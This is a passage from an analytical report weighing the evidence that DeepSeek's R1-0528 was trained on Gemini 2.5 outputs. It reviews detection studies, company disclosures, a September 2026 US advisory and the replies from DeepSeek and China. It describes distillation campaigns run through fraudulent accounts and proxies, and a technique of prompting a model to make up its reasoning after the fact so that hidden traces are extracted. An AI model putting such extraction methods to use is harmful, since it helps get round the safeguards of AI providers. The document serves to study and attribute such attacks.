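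The full Gemini 2.5 Pro traces from spring 2025 are harder to get because Google stopped showing them, but the test wouldn't need many. The controlled studies used about 200 prompts per question set, so someone who saved a few hundred traces from AI Studio, along with their prompts, could supply enough. Researchers would also need answers to the same prompts from other plausible teachers.

The main thing missing is a set of comparable models known not to be distilled from Gemini. R1-0528 had more reinforcement learning than the January R1, which alone might make long, orderly reasoning like Gemini's more likely. Testing this would mean giving DeepSeek's base model similar training without any Gemini text and measuring how far its score for Gemini rises. Reaching Chen and Du's p-value would take 50 such models, and DeepSeek hasn't published its data or full training method. Using other companies'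 reasoning models would be cheaper, but few developers disclose enough for anyone to be sure their models are independent of Gemini.

A narrower test could check whether DeepSeek trained on particular questions. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, found that a student model is more certain of each token when it answers questions from its training set. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the s1 data, their method rated a training question as more familiar than an unseen one about 92% of the time. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of unseen questions, it caught 47% of the training questions. Someone could try this on R1-0528 with the questions in s1K, but a positive result wouldn't identify the teacher, because other datasets pair the same questions with R1's traces.

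Google may be better able than any outsider to run a decisive test. Chen and Du's design assumes that the teacher's owner has logs of the prompts the suspect's developer sent, and uses those prompts as the test questions. If Google could trace such logs to DeepSeek, the logs themselves would show that DeepSeek had collected Gemini's replies more convincingly than any similarity score could. The test would then show whether DeepSeek trained R1-0528 on those replies.

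## Account records, official accusations and DeepSeek's answers

Google's records could show whether DeepSeek collected Gemini's answers in spring 2025, but Google doesn't appear to have published any. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how DeepSeek used their models, and in September 2026 three US agencies said DeepSeek had distilled Gemini 2.5. Each of these accounts summarizes records that outsiders can't inspect.

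OpenAI's suspicions became public in January 2025, days after the first R1 came out. Nolan reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks didn't describe the evidence. OpenAI declined to give details, saying only that it worked with its partner Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and cut off the accounts responsible. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and that OpenAI believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Microsoft hold the account records, and neither seems to have released them.

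In April 2025, the US House of Representatives' committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used OpenAI's models unlawfully to create R1. R1-0528 came out six weeks later, so the finding concerned the January model. The suspicious transfers were earlier still. At most, this evidence suggests that DeepSeek had already distilled one American company's models, which would make it less surprising if DeepSeek later distilled Google's.

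### What three companies disclosed in February 2026

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said an internal review had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work and that of "other US frontier labs". That phrase could include Google, but OpenAI's account records would cover only DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models.

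*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that OpenAI released the memo publicly. OpenAI did not release the account records behind it. The brief also says that "some AI developers" accused DeepSeek of stealing from Gemini shortly after an updated R1 came out in June 2025. The update came out in May, and Paech had only suggested that DeepSeek probably trained on Gemini's outputs. The brief gives no new evidence for the claim, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

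Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own account of distillation on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary it normally shows. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that whoever sent them wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

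Google did not name a company or country as the source of those prompts. It attributed the wider set of attempts to copy its models to researchers and private companies around the world. The report mainly covers the last quarter of 2025, so the campaign probably came too late to have helped train R1-0528. The report shows that Google could detect large-scale attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning by then. It is unknown whether Google had detected any in the spring.

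Some later accounts make Google's threat report sound more specific than it was. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), a think-tank official's testimony to the House committee, lists Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation. The testimony cites the threat report, but Google didn't accuse any Chinese firm of distillation in that report. Google doesn't appear to have ever publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling Gemini for R1-0528.

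In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, compared with over 13 million for MiniMax and over 3.4 million for Moonshot.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, information attached to the requests and other technical clues. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic said it had traced them to specific researchers there. A model's prose can't provide this kind of evidence. But Anthropic published no logs with the post, so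 outsiders can't check the attribution. The company also had a policy interest in making it, because the same post argued for controls on chip exports to China.

The 150,000 exchanges could matter even at a share of less than 1%, since Jang and colleagues needed only 200 answers to give a small student model a new teacher's style. A much larger model might need more answers.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning for finished answers, which would produce step-by-step training text even if Claude's own reasoning traces stayed hidden. If DeepSeek used Gemini the same way for R1-0528, it wouldn't have needed the full traces that Google showed on its website until 20 May.

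Anthropic said DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for answers the grader scores highly, so it could change the model's style without the company copying any of the grader's text. Using Gemini as a grader could therefore also explain a resemblance to Gemini, although nobody has presented evidence that DeepSeek did this.

Anthropic's post doesn't date DeepSeek's requests or connect them to a particular DeepSeek model. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had yet responded publicly to the allegations.

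### From the White House memo to the September advisory

The US government took up the companies' complaints in the spring. On 23 April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of distilling American models through proxy accounts. Collins's *Extraction and distillation* describes a cable in which the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have drawn on its findings.

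On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which mentions Gemini 2.5. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies used resellers and other intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection.

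The agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised campaign to generate synthetic training data. They said that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled data and capabilities from twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". The twelve include Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of the data.

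This is much closer to Paech's claim than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed. It names the right Google model and says that DeepSeek trained on its outputs, not just that DeepSeek had access to it. The agencies also listed "creative and occupational writing optimization" among the capabilities they said DeepSeek took, and Paech's evidence came from creative writing.

The agencies didn't list mathematics among the capabilities DeepSeek targeted, even though R1-0528 improved greatly at it. They did list it in their entry on Moonshot, so they seem to have treated it as a separate category. But they also said in general terms that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning, which could cover mathematics. They didn't say which capabilities came from which models, so the creative writing could have come from Claude or GPT instead of Gemini.

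### Which models fit the dates

The DeepSeek entry doesn't name R1-0528. It describes R1 as "released in early 2025", which fits the January model, but most of the twelve models didn't exist then. The table compares their release dates with those of the original R1 (20 January 2025) and R1-0528 (28 May 2025).

| Model on the DeepSeek list | First released | Before the January R1? | Before R1-0528? |
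|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" (probably GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini) | July 2024 or April 2025 | Possibly | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025, as an experimental version | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | No | Yes |
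| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the January R1, and the two Gemini models could not have. If DeepSeek used Gemini 2.5 to train any version of R1, that version must have been R1-0528, the only major update to R1 after Gemini 2.5 appeared. This is inferred from the dates, because the agencies never said which version they meant.

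They also didn't say which American models DeepSeek used for R1 and which for V3. DeepSeek released an update to V3 on 24 March 2025, a day before Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost certainly rules that version out. But DeepSeek released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and could have trained either one on Gemini answers it had collected in the spring. The advisory could therefore be accurate even if R1-0528 wasn't trained on Gemini's answers.

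The word "Preview" slightly favours the earlier model. Google sold access to Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label from April 2025 until its general release in mid-June. Moonshot's entry, which covers activity from at least mid-2025, lists "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash" without the label. If the agencies copied the names from usage records, DeepSeek's requests probably date from around the time it was preparing R1-0528. But Google also released a preview of 2.5 Pro in early June, after R1-0528 came out, and another of 2.5 Flash in September.

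The last models on the list are harder to reconcile with the agencies' dates. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out between August and late September, so DeepSeek couldn't have distilled them by mid-2025. Grok 4 came out in early July, which might just count as mid-2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies said, or some models don't belong on the list.

A longer campaign seems more likely. V3.2 came out late enough for DeepSeek to have used all twelve models in training it, and the advisory's reference to "V3 models" could include it. In Ko and colleagues' test, V3.2 split evenly between three companies' styles, which is consistent with a longer campaign but doesn't prove it. If the campaign lasted longer, some or all of the Gemini data may have gone into V3.2 instead of R1-0528.

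The dating problem doesn't directly affect the two Gemini entries, since both models were available before mid-2025. But it makes the list less reliable on details, as do the two OpenAI model names that don't match any real product. Whoever compiled the list may have combined information from several sources without checking release dates. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* added another mistake by referring to DeepSeek's "R1 and R3 models", since DeepSeek has no model called R3.

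### Where the agencies' evidence came from

The agencies' entry on DeepSeek doesn't include the number of requests, dates for individual models or account records. It also doesn't specify whether the information came from the AI companies, the agencies' own intelligence or both.

At least some of the advisory's information probably came from Anthropic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory describes a way to extract hidden reasoning by asking a model, after it has answered, to make up an account of how it reached the answer. Anthropic had described the same technique in very similar terms in February. If other companies also supplied information, Google may have told the agencies about DeepSeek's use of Gemini, but neither Google nor the agencies have confirmed this. Because the source is unknown, it would be a mistake to treat the companies'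 claims and the advisory as fully independent evidence.

The agencies said that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web pointed out, is different from government direction. But the agencies stated without qualification that DeepSeek had distilled the listed models. Three security agencies can see information that the public can't, so their statement deserves more weight than an anonymous user's impression. Readers still can't tell how strong the evidence is for any one model on the list.

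### What DeepSeek has denied

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have publicly answered the claim about Gemini, but it has denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The denial was in its replies to referees, which *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing AI-written text, including many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't added such text deliberately.

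Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and says that after the referees commented, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of training data it had used. Referees can ask for explanations, but they normally don't inspect a company's servers or account records.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to DeepSeek's denial. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero entirely through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers without worked examples to imitate. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek could therefore get most of R1's mathematical ability without another company's reasoning traces.

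R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the public R1 in several stages, some of which used example answers. The finished model scored 79.8% on the same mathematics problems, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users are likely to prefer, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. If DeepSeek used a similar process for R1-0528, Gemini's answers could have affected its writing more than its mathematics.

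Mahmood read the same research much less charitably, estimating in testimony that DeepSeek's researchers had originally used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The testimony cites DeepSeek's paper, in which Guo and colleagues describe collecting thousands of examples to prepare R1 for reinforcement learning. Their main account of the method doesn't attribute those examples to OpenAI, so the estimate is a guess about where they came from.

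DeepSeek's denial to the referees is also fairly narrow. It concerned reasoning examples, so it doesn't rule out training on other kinds of text, such as stories. It was about OpenAI's models and the January R1, so it doesn't contradict the claim that DeepSeek used Gemini's outputs four months later, even though R1-0528 was already public when the paper appeared.

DeepSeek has mostly stayed silent since then. It didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. None of the six companies in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. DeepSeek rarely answers reporters and had also ignored Bloomberg's questions about the R1-0528 release itself, so its silence, even on such a specific accusation, is very weak evidence of guilt.

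### The Chinese government's reply

A day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy separately called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

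The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of distilling models without permission and concealing who they were. In its reported comments, the ministry didn't address whether DeepSeek did either.

Chen and Li also objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. This is a fair criticism of the DeepSeek entry, because readers have to accept the list of models on the agencies' authority.

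### New reports about Gemini

At the start of December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distill Google's latest models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to exploit. Faisal's summary of the report, *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026), identifies the models as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for them, with patterns resembling distillation by Chinese companies. According to two people familiar with its internal discussions, cited in the same report and in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), it was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defences.

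Google hadn't commented publicly. One commentator Mowshowitz quoted in 2025 had guessed that DeepSeek switched to Gemini because OpenAI had become better at preventing distillation. The Information's sources describe Chinese companies making a similar switch in 2026, which makes that guess more plausible, but The Information didn't name the companies or say whether DeepSeek was among them.
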